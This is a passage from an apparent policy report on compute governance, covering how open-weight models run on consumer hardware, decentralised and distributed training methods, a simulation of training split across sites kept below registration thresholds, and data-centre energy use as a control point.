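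Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not by enough to close the tenfold gap between the poorer companies and the richest. Distillation may explain much of the difference between the lag that the simple theory predicts and the lag that Epoch AI observes. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and MiniMax may have collected up to 100 billion tokens of them.

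Companies can make distillation harder by keeping their best models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. If they did, open and small models would probably fall further behind. But this works only while the best teacher models are closed. R1 and Kimi K3 are both open-weight models, so anyone who rents enough chips can use them to generate as many answers as a student model needs.

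## Running models on consumer machines and scattered hardware

Running a downloaded open-weight model requires a machine with enough memory to hold all the parameters and a processor that can read them quickly enough to produce text at a useful speed. Both requirements are easy to calculate, and hobbyists have tested the calculations on very large models.

### What limits a single machine

A model handles a request in two stages. It processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor must read every active parameter from memory again. The arithmetic for a single token is so slight that the processor mostly waits for data. This sets a ceiling on writing speed for one user:

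tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory per second. Processing the prompt needs fast arithmetic and generating the answer needs high memory bandwidth, so the two stages suit different machines. Willison describes how the makers of Exo, a program that runs models across several computers, split the work between two desktops. An NVIDIA machine with fast arithmetic but only 273 gigabytes per second of bandwidth processed the prompt, and an Apple Mac Studio with slower arithmetic but 819 gigabytes per second generated the answer.

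The ceiling applies to each user separately. If several requests arrive together, the processor can batch them, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. Total output then rises almost in proportion to the number of requests, until the processor's arithmetic speed or the memory needed for each conversation becomes the limit.

Quantisation stores parameters in fewer bits, which reduces both the memory they occupy and the amount of data the machine has to read. A 4-bit number has 16 possible values, so the software divides the parameters into small groups, gives each group a scale factor, and rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 steps. Compared with 16-bit storage, this cuts the size to about a quarter and raises the maximum speed about fourfold. Rounding reduces accuracy, usually only a little at 4 bits and more below that.

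Take a model with 31 billion parameters, about the largest that counts as small:

memory: 31 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 15.5 GB

ceiling: 1,792 GB/s ÷ 15.5 GB ≈ 115 tokens a second

The bandwidth figure is for NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card, whose 32 gigabytes of memory can hold the model with room left for the conversation. A single card can therefore generate text far faster than anyone reads, using a model that is well under a year behind the best closed models on general benchmarks.

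Larger models can run on personal machines mainly because the processor reads only their active parameters for each token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, generates 8 to 12 tokens a second on a high-end Apple laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active, and it generates 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

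With a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, the sums are:

memory: 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

read for each token: 32 × 10^9 × 0.5 bytes = 16 GB

ceiling: 819 GB/s ÷ 16 GB ≈ 51 tokens a second

The 2025 Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, which is just enough for the model in theory but slightly too little in practice. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model of this size from Moonshot, takes over 600 gigabytes. Scale factors also take up space, and developers usually keep some parts of a model at higher precision. To run the model on one machine, the owner has to compress it further. Hugging Face's *Aiming to create the best quality quants for a single Mac Studio* lists a version of the later Kimi K2.6 made for this purpose, apparently at about 3 bits per parameter.

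The latest Mac Studio has a memory bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes a second, which allows at most about 75 tokens a second, but its maximum memory is still 512 gigabytes (Apple, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, the 512-gigabyte version costs at least $22,299. Its 2025 predecessor cost $11,699 in Geerling's configuration, so the price of a lot of memory in one machine has risen.

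People with less money can leave most of the model on disk and load only the parameters that each token needs. Willison (2026) describes a user who ran the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. At that speed a 1,000-token answer takes 28 minutes, which is too slow for most purposes but might not deter somebody who needs only one answer.

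### What these machines achieve

Geerling tested four Mac Studios, worth just under $40,000, on loan from Apple. The table gives the speeds AppleInsider reported from those tests, along with other single-user measurements. The figure for Kimi K3 comes from MindStudio, a company that sells AI software, and is less certain.

| Model | Machine | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | One laptop | 40 to 60 |
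| DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion parameters | One Mac Studio | 21.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Four Mac Studios | 32.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | Two Mac Studios | 21.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Four Mac Studios | 28.3 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | Four Mac Studios | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | One iPhone, reading from storage | 0.6 |

Real speeds fall well short of the ceilings. DeepSeek V3.1 has 37 billion active parameters, so its ceiling at 4 bits on one Mac Studio is 44 tokens a second, but it reached about half of that. Four machines were only about one and a half times as fast as one. The software was new, and Geerling had to restart the cluster repeatedly.

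Still, about 20 tokens a second is enough for real work. That is 1.7 million tokens a day, whereas the novices in the 2025 biology trial used an estimated 230,000. Long tasks are more of a problem. The Kimi K3 cluster took about four hours to build a web application for MindStudio, while a cloud service using other models took 15 minutes. Agents spend much of their time reading files and tool results, and the cluster processed prompts at only 238 tokens a second.

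The connection between the machines greatly affects how fast a model runs, even when they share a desk. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2 generated 5 tokens a second over a standard connection and 25 over the lower-delay kind Geerling used. Geerling puts the delay at 300 microseconds for the standard connection and under 50 for the faster one. Delays over the internet are hundreds of times longer.

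### One copy split among distant machines

One way to split a model across machines is tensor parallelism, in which every machine holds a slice of every layer and the machines combine their results within each layer. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer makes 120 exchanges for each token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, roughly the delay between distant homes, one token takes six seconds.

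Internet systems therefore use pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next. If eight home machines share the trillion-parameter model, each token has to make eight trips, including the one back to the start:

8 × 50 ms = 400 ms per token, or 2.5 tokens a second

Each token depends on the one before it, so a single user can't avoid the wait. Faster broadband hardly helps, because each message is only about 13 kilobytes and the delay comes mostly from distance and routing. Each machine also needs 62.5 gigabytes for its share of the parameters, about twice the memory of one RTX 5090. With one RTX 5090 per home, the model would need at least 16 homes and would generate 1.25 tokens a second at best.

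Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, showed that people can run a large model by pooling their graphics cards. Its users ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parallax* that Petals had no overall plan for dividing up the work, so the slowest participants often slowed everyone down. Their system, also called Parallax, keeps each copy of the model within one region. Splitting a copy across more machines adds delay, so Parallax uses as few machines per copy as possible and runs more copies to serve more users. On volunteers' machines, it averaged 1.58 times the output of earlier decentralised systems, with models of up to tens of billions of parameters.

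In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) split a 30-billion-parameter model among three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Transfers between the cards took 57% of the running time, compared with 18% when the cards were in one data centre.

The BloomBee system extends Petals. It compresses messages and splits each batch into smaller groups, so that a card can work on one group while another is in transit. On connections of 20 megabits a second, with the same model, BloomBee generated 67 tokens a second and Petals about 38. BloomBee's total was spread across 32 simultaneous requests, so each user got about two tokens a second. The test also imitated home connections by slowing the links inside a data centre, apparently without adding the longer delays of the real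 internet. Using fewer machines also helped. When the software moved the stored conversations from the cards to ordinary memory, two cards could hold the whole model, and they generated 22% more tokens a second than three.

Speculative decoding might reduce the effect of the delay for a single user. A small model on the user's machine guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Chen and colleagues found that this slowed BloomBee down at home connection speeds, because every link had to carry the guesses for 32 requests. One user's guesses are a much smaller load. If the small model sent five guesses at a time over 100-megabit links and each pass yielded three tokens, a pass through eight homes would take about 440 milliseconds, and the user would get nearly seven tokens a second instead of 2.5. That is still slower than two Mac Studios on a desk, so anyone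 who can afford those has little reason to use the network.

### Separate copies in many places

When each machine holds a whole model, the copies don't wait for one another, and the network carries only prompts and answers. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second sends about 200 bytes a second, which an old telephone modem could carry. If a model fits on one gaming card, a thousand cards in a thousand homes can run as many copies as a thousand cards in one building.

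Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, propose a market in which owners of idle graphics cards sell inference to strangers. Their main concern is trust. A seller could secretly run a smaller model and keep the savings, and checking an answer costs about as much as producing it. Their solution is to hold back each seller's earnings for a week and repeat a random sample of the jobs. Cheating doesn't pay if

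chance of an audit × chance the audit detects cheating × earnings at stake ≥ gain from cheating

A busy seller has more to lose, so the market can check a smaller share of that seller's jobs. With a 90% detection rate and a twofold safety margin, the market needs to repeat only about one job per seller every three days, however many jobs the seller does. This only works if audits rarely accuse honest sellers. If sellers will accept losing 1% of their income to false accusations, the error rate must stay below 0.9%. That may be hard to achieve because honest sellers using different kinds of graphics card can get different answers to the same job.

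An early version of such a market, BeeNet, already exists. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests and all succeeded, but every reply carried the same cluster label, so the test is not evidence that the market works across independent owners' machines. At BeeNet's prices an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens, which may not cover the electricity. A 350-watt card that handles one request at a time, at 100 tokens a second, uses 7.8 cents of electricity per million tokens, even at the cheap rate of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the card handles requests in batches and reaches 400 tokens a second, the electricity costs 1.9 cents. Owners can therefore cover their electricity only if the market finds enough customers to keep their cards busy.

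A market like this has a serious drawback for somebody planning a crime, because the owner of the card can read the prompts. A state or company that buys its own cards avoids this problem and doesn't need audits. Criminals who hijack other people's computers don't have to pay for them, but an owner may notice the load.

### Why data centres are cheaper

Data centres gain most from batching because they have the most requests to combine. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB300 NVL72 vs MI300X* tests Kimi models with a trillion parameters on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips. When each user gets 63 tokens a second, the rack serves about 1,200 users at once and a million tokens cost 6.3 cents. When each user gets 143 tokens a second, the rack serves about 26 users and a million tokens cost 88 cents, 14 times as much.

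A home user can't easily copy this, even with several requests to run at once. When a model uses only a small share of its parameters at a time, different requests use different parts of it, so the requests in a small batch share few of the weights read from memory. Each part serves many requests only when the batch contains hundreds of them.

SemiAnalysis uses prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and counts both. A million written tokens therefore cost about 57 cents, including the eight million that the model reads. Compare two of the 2025 Mac Studios, at $23,400 for the pair, writing 21.6 tokens a second day and night for four years:

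$23,400 ÷ 35,040 hours ≈ $0.67 an hour

$0.67 ÷ 78,000 tokens ≈ $8.60 per million tokens

That is 15 times the data-centre cost, not counting electricity or the time spent reading prompts. The ratio is uncertain, since SemiAnalysis warns that its costs for some set-ups count only some of the chips. Part of the gap also comes from the data centre's newer hardware. On the older H200, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI355X* gives 43 cents per million tokens, or $3.90 per million tokens written, which is a little under half the cost on the Macs.

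A difference of this size matters little to someone who wants one private copy, but it is decisive for anyone who needs a million. At 63 tokens a second each, a million copies of the trillion-parameter model would need about 56,000 of the newest chips, 118 megawatts and $3.1 million a day. Running them on pairs of Mac Studios would take two million machines, an order Apple would presumably notice. It would cost about $16 million a day, and each copy would generate text at a third of the speed.

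The world's supply of chips also limits how many copies of a model can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on prompt length. A million copies, each generating 50 tokens a second, would use between 0.25% and 10% of that capacity.

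Small models are the exception. If a gaming card reaches 400 tokens a second in batches, it can run eight copies of the 31-billion-parameter model at 50 tokens a second each. A million copies would then need 125,000 cards, which would cost about $310 million at $2,500 a card. The cards would draw perhaps 50 to 70 megawatts, and the owner could spread them over thousands of ordinary buildings. A government could afford this, and satellite images would not reveal it. However, a million copies of a small model may not be able to do what a million copies of a frontier model could.

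### How much sixteen chips can do

Chips made for data centres don't have to be in a large data centre, and a small group of them can do a surprising amount. Suppose 16 H100s run the trillion-parameter model at a tenth of their peak speed, about 10^14 operations a second each:

16 chips: 16 × 10^14 = 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second

one copy at 50 tokens a second: 2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12

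1.6 × 10^15 / 3.2 × 10^12 = 500 copies

The same chips could run only 53 copies of the earlier example model, which has 300 billion active parameters, because each of its tokens takes about ten times as much arithmetic. The chips have enough memory for the current model's copies. Of their 1,280 gigabytes, the parameters take up 600, which leaves about 1.4 gigabytes for each copy's conversation.

Measurements suggest that 500 is optimistic. SemiAnalysis found that an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100 and better memory, processes 792 tokens a second when each user receives 48. Sixteen H200s would process about 12,700 tokens a second, but only a ninth of those are written by the model rather than read from prompts, so they would serve about 29 users. The H200s ran at about 5% of peak speed, half of what the calculation assumes, and most of their computation went to reading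 prompts, which the calculation leaves out.

Software can keep a prompt in memory and reuse it, so agents that work on one task for hours would do better than in this test. The number of useful copies is probably between 30 and 500, depending on how much they have to read. The earlier estimate of 97,000 copies on 29,000 chips rests on the same assumptions and could fall to about 6,000 with long prompts.

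SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of an H100 to a large cloud company that owns it at $1.17 an hour, about a fifth of the 2024 rental price. At that rate, 16 would cost $450 a day. They would draw 20 kilowatts, which many office buildings could supply, and some proposals would require owners to register only clusters of more than 16 such chips.

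## Training across many small sites: experiments and a simulation

Compute controls are strongest when a developer trains a capable general-purpose model, because that has so far required large facilities. If developers could do the same training in hundreds of ordinary buildings, regulators would lose sight of the stage of AI development they can now see best.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that people often confuse in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several sites and coordinates the work, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute hardware over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge. Both rely on the same techniques, but a decentralised run might lack what a distributed run has, an owner whom a government can fine or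 order to stop.

Distributed training between large data centres already works well. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. Splitting a run this way does little to hide it, because the sites are still large. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 23-site network for companies short of electricity, and even there every site is at least 300 megawatts. Runs on small sites with ordinary internet connections are a harder problem for regulators.

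### How sites can train together over slow connections

In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. After every step, the sites exchange their gradients, which are lists of proposed changes to the parameters, and all of them apply the average. The copies stay identical, but the traffic is enormous. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if home connections, uploading at 60 megabits a second, had to carry the training of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters:

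one exchange: 2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10^6 bits a second) ≈ 8 days

whole run: 235,000 exchanges × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Low-communication training makes the exchanges much rarer. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each of M sites trains its own copy alone for H steps. The sites then average their changes and start again from the result:

average change = (1/M) × sum over sites of (shared parameters − site's parameters after H steps)

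new shared parameters = shared parameters − α × average change

The number α sets how far the shared model moves. DiLoCo also carries part of each change over into the next round, which improves the result. Raising H to 500 cut traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

The loss of quality grows with the number of sites, because copies that train alone drift apart and their changes partly cancel out. According to Epoch AI, going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a central run to match its quality (1.5^4.4 ≈ 6). *SPICE* (November 2026) reports a smaller loss when each site exchanges fewer parameters with more partners.

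Sites can also compress what they send. In the method behind Covenant-72B, the largest model in the table below, a site takes each block of 4,096 changes and sends only the 64 largest. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

4,096 × 32 bits ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

That is 146 times less data. The site saves what it holds back and adds most of it to the next update, so small changes still count eventually.

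### What developers have trained this way

The table compares five training runs with Grok 4's, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most Epoch AI lists for any known model. The compute figures come from the factor-of-six rule.

| Run | Machines | Parameters and tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times as much |
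| Consilience, 2025 | Selected contributors | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | Up to 20 groups of at least eight B200s | 72.7 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |
| Google's largest published test, April 2026 | Eight groups of Google's own chips | 5 billion, 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 17,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |

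Some developers have trained larger models over slow links. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a system that can train a 107-billion-parameter model across clusters linked at one gigabit per second. But parameter count alone doesn't show how much training a model received.

INTELLECT-1 and Consilience showed that the method runs, but not that it produces good models. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%, no better than guessing. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 67% for its model. That is about level with Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text, which scored 66% but did better on several other tests. Covenant's data was also newer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its score is due to the training method.

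Anyone with eight B200s could join Covenant's run, but few people own that many of these NVIDIA data-centre chips, which are more than twice as fast as the H100. The groups trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give the download speed as 500 megabits a second, which looks too low. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so collecting 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. If the figure should be in megabytes, the timing roughly fits, but each group would have needed a connection of several gigabits a second, far faster than a normal home's.

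Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of volunteers with gaming cards. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how each machine held only one slice of the model, so a card with little memory could take part. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the result was still close to that of a central run. The network got 63% as much training out of each unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have. But at 170,000 tokens a second, it was doing only the work of about 22 H100s:

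6 × 8.6 × 10^9 × 170,000 ≈ 8.8 × 10^15 operations a second

8.8 × 10^15 ÷ (4 × 10^14 per H100) ≈ 22

Three ordinary servers could have replaced the network of hobbyists' graphics cards. Each card adds little computing power, so such a network would have to grow enormously to matter for frontier training.

Google's work involves distributed training by a single owner, mainly to cope with hardware failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) lets sites train without waiting for each other. A central program collects whatever updates arrive within a short window and gives more weight to those from groups that have processed more text. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for the best conventional method. The 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text benchmarks,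 almost the same as the 70.1 scored by a conventionally trained equivalent.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The system can combine older and newer chips in the same run. These are the best-controlled results on quality, but the direct comparisons go up to only eight copies and 9 billion parameters, and they provide little evidence about training across thousands of small sites.

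### How fast it might grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this and that the harder problem is gathering enough chips.

Two earlier networks suggest how many chips volunteers and investors might provide. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training network of that speed could complete 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4's training run used. The Bitcoin network contains some $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants directly, whereas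 the organizers of a training network have to persuade participants that a share in a model will be worth something, even though it will compete with free models from companies such as Moonshot.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI expects that today's networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but will not reach the frontier this decade. The public runs of 2026 are behind even the trend. Covenant-72B is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest earlier runs, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, trained its later INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

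### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model that can already write learns to solve problems. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, so separate copies of the model can do it on scattered machines. The machines send back text, which is far less data than gradients, and occasionally download new parameters.

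In asynchronous reinforcement learning, sites don't need the latest parameters. They keep generating attempts with a version two to five updates old while the new one downloads. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the download is 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which takes about 28 minutes on an average American connection. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, improving an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with attempts from over 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

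Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though this may be due to the training recipe rather than the use of scattered machines. There is newer evidence that scattered hardware can adapt a model at least as well as ordinary methods. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compressed training over slow links matched or beat uncompressed training for several kinds of adaptation, including training for reasoning.

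Someone who starts with a downloaded open-weight model needs only further training, which is easier to spread across many sites than training from scratch. Distributed training therefore weakens compute controls more than the slow progress in training models from scratch this way suggests.

### A simulation of training on unregistered sites

No developer is known to have tried to train a large model in secret across scattered sites. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated what it would cost. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, took the strictest limit from a proposed treaty that would require owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The simulated developer keeps every site below that limit, has connections of 100 megabits a second and can train for up to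 two years.

| Target (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Compute a well-planned central run would need for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The targets are the limit in the proposed treaty and the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. The cost rises about 19-fold for the first tenfold increase in compute and over 120-fold for the second, because efficiency losses grow with the number of sites. In the largest run, the chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations. Compression and drift between copies reduce this to the equivalent of 10^26 operations at a single site. Limited memory at each site also makes the model too small for so much training, which reduces the equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25.

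Rahman finds that scattering the hardware roughly triples its cost at 10^25 FLOP. If the price of a central cluster rises in proportion to compute, scattered hardware would cost nearly 40 times as much as a central cluster at 10^26 FLOP. That would deter any company with a legal alternative, but perhaps not a state without one.

The middle row is the most worrying, because its 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP is slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, a model that matches Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. A developer would also need Moonshot's skill and data, and would have to make do with a much smaller model. Secret runs of this size would have little point at present, since anyone can download Kimi K2.5 for free, but they would become attractive if governments stopped companies from releasing such models. Even the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to less than a twentieth of Grok 4's compute, so the table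 doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that scattered hardware can produce models as capable as the current frontier. Only better algorithms could make up the difference.

All of these figures depend on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main losses to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Less favourable assumptions about one kind of compression halve the quality-adjusted compute of a very large run. The simulation also assumes that the largest runs have tens of trillions of tokens of fresh text and that all sites finish each round at the same moment. However, low-communication methods keep improving. Covenant's compression, for example, was nine times stronger than Rahman had first assumed.

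Connection speed matters most. In the simulation, cutting it from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Rahman treats Covenant's short pauses as confirmation that slow connections needn't delay training. If Covenant's contributors really had connections of several gigabits a second, the pauses are much weaker evidence of this, and the true costs could be well above those in the table.

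Rahman aims to fix the rules, mostly with remedies that exploit the extra resources of every kind that a run spread across many sites needs. A registry of chips, with a way for each chip to prove its location, would work well against private groups and moderately well against states. It would take years to cover most hardware, because existing chips can't prove where they are. A second registration threshold, based on memory as well as speed, would force a developer to use about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model by about half.

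Each extra site also needs people to buy, install and repair machines, and any of them might report the operation. Rahman proposes paying them to do so, as the American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone else. The simulation calculates only hardware costs, so it doesn't estimate how likely these measures are to catch anyone.

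### Whether it is a serious policy problem yet

In 2024, before most of the experiments, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that customers could split a training run among several data centres so that it would not look large at any of them. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring" and consider it much more feasible than before, though they don't know how likely anyone is to attempt it.

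Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, even when the chips at all their sites are counted, and a government can track their purchases. Cloud companies know who rents a lot of hardware and could share that information with one another. They also argue that the sites would still be too big to hide, and that linking them would take conspicuous work on fibre-optic cables.

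The point about cables is weaker now, because Covenant's contributors used existing internet connections, though for a run a thousand times smaller than Grok 4's. The point about purchases is still strong for frontier models. Even on Rahman's assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run requires $3.8 billion of hardware, and very few buyers could explain such an order. It fails at 10^24 FLOP, where the hardware costs $1.6 million, an ordinary purchase for a university. So scattered training threatens a strict treaty with low limits much more than current laws, which apply to companies that have no reason to hide. Transformer makes an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs neither huge sites nor new cables.

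Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, because low-communication training changes where developers can use chips but not how many they need, and large companies can adopt any improvement themselves. For this reason, they still see value in export controls. They also think decentralised training could limit the power of a few companies and let people contribute private data without handing it over. They are more concerned that nobody could shut down a network with no owner.

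Today's networks do have a central point. Covenant's contributors passed their updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare, and a validator program determined whose work counted. In Pluralis's network, every machine has to join through a single gatekeeper program. A court could probably have halted either run with an order to one or two companies. Developers want to remove these central points, but Kryś and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that nobody had built a training network without them.

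## What observation of data centres shows about energy as a control

Training and running a model both take electricity, whether the chips are in one building or a thousand, and governments already decide who may build a power plant or connect to the grid. They might therefore be able to use energy as a control even where nobody owns the training network. Most of the evidence comes from analysts at Epoch AI and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

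### Where the computing is

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million were probably running, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 50 million around the end of 2026.

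Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*). The companies that develop the leading models used much less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. Together they used about 38% of the 16 million total. The individual figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

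About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure doubtful. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That many actual H100s would draw about 900 megawatts, so ownership records can omit chips that need as much power as one of the world's largest data centres.

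The split between cloud and on-premise machines is less well known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner but doesn't show how many each owner rents out. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, Oracle rents out most of its chips, and Meta has no cloud business. The five giants own all but 29% of the chips, and that remainder is shared by banks, universities, other private owners, smaller cloud companies and nearly all Chinese firms. On-premise machines therefore probably hold a small share of specialised AI chips. Gaming cards presumably aren't included in these counts.

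Research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, and serving customers took the rest. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers. If that still held in 2025, final training runs, which compute thresholds are meant to catch, used less than an eighth of OpenAI's compute and presumably about the same share of its electricity.

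### How much electricity, and what limits it

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Their consumption grew 17% that year, and that of AI-focused sites grew 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That report projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's November 2026 projection is about 1,000 terawatt-hours, roughly double the 2025 figure (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026).

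AI's share is harder to estimate. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw 19.6 gigawatts and hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute. If the remaining sites are equally efficient, AI data centres have a total capacity of about 43 gigawatts, and their average draw is typically 60% to 80% of that. The 46% could be anywhere from 30% to 79%, so the total capacity could be anywhere from 25 to 65 gigawatts.

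Electricity is only one of several limits on data centre growth. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. The agency expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Finance is also a limit, because the largest technology companies, which invested over $400 billion in 2025, can no longer fund all their data centres themselves.

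Connecting to the grid is slow. In the United States, according to Epoch AI, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Nobody intended these delays as a safety measure, but they already slow AI development somewhat.

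### How analysts find a large site

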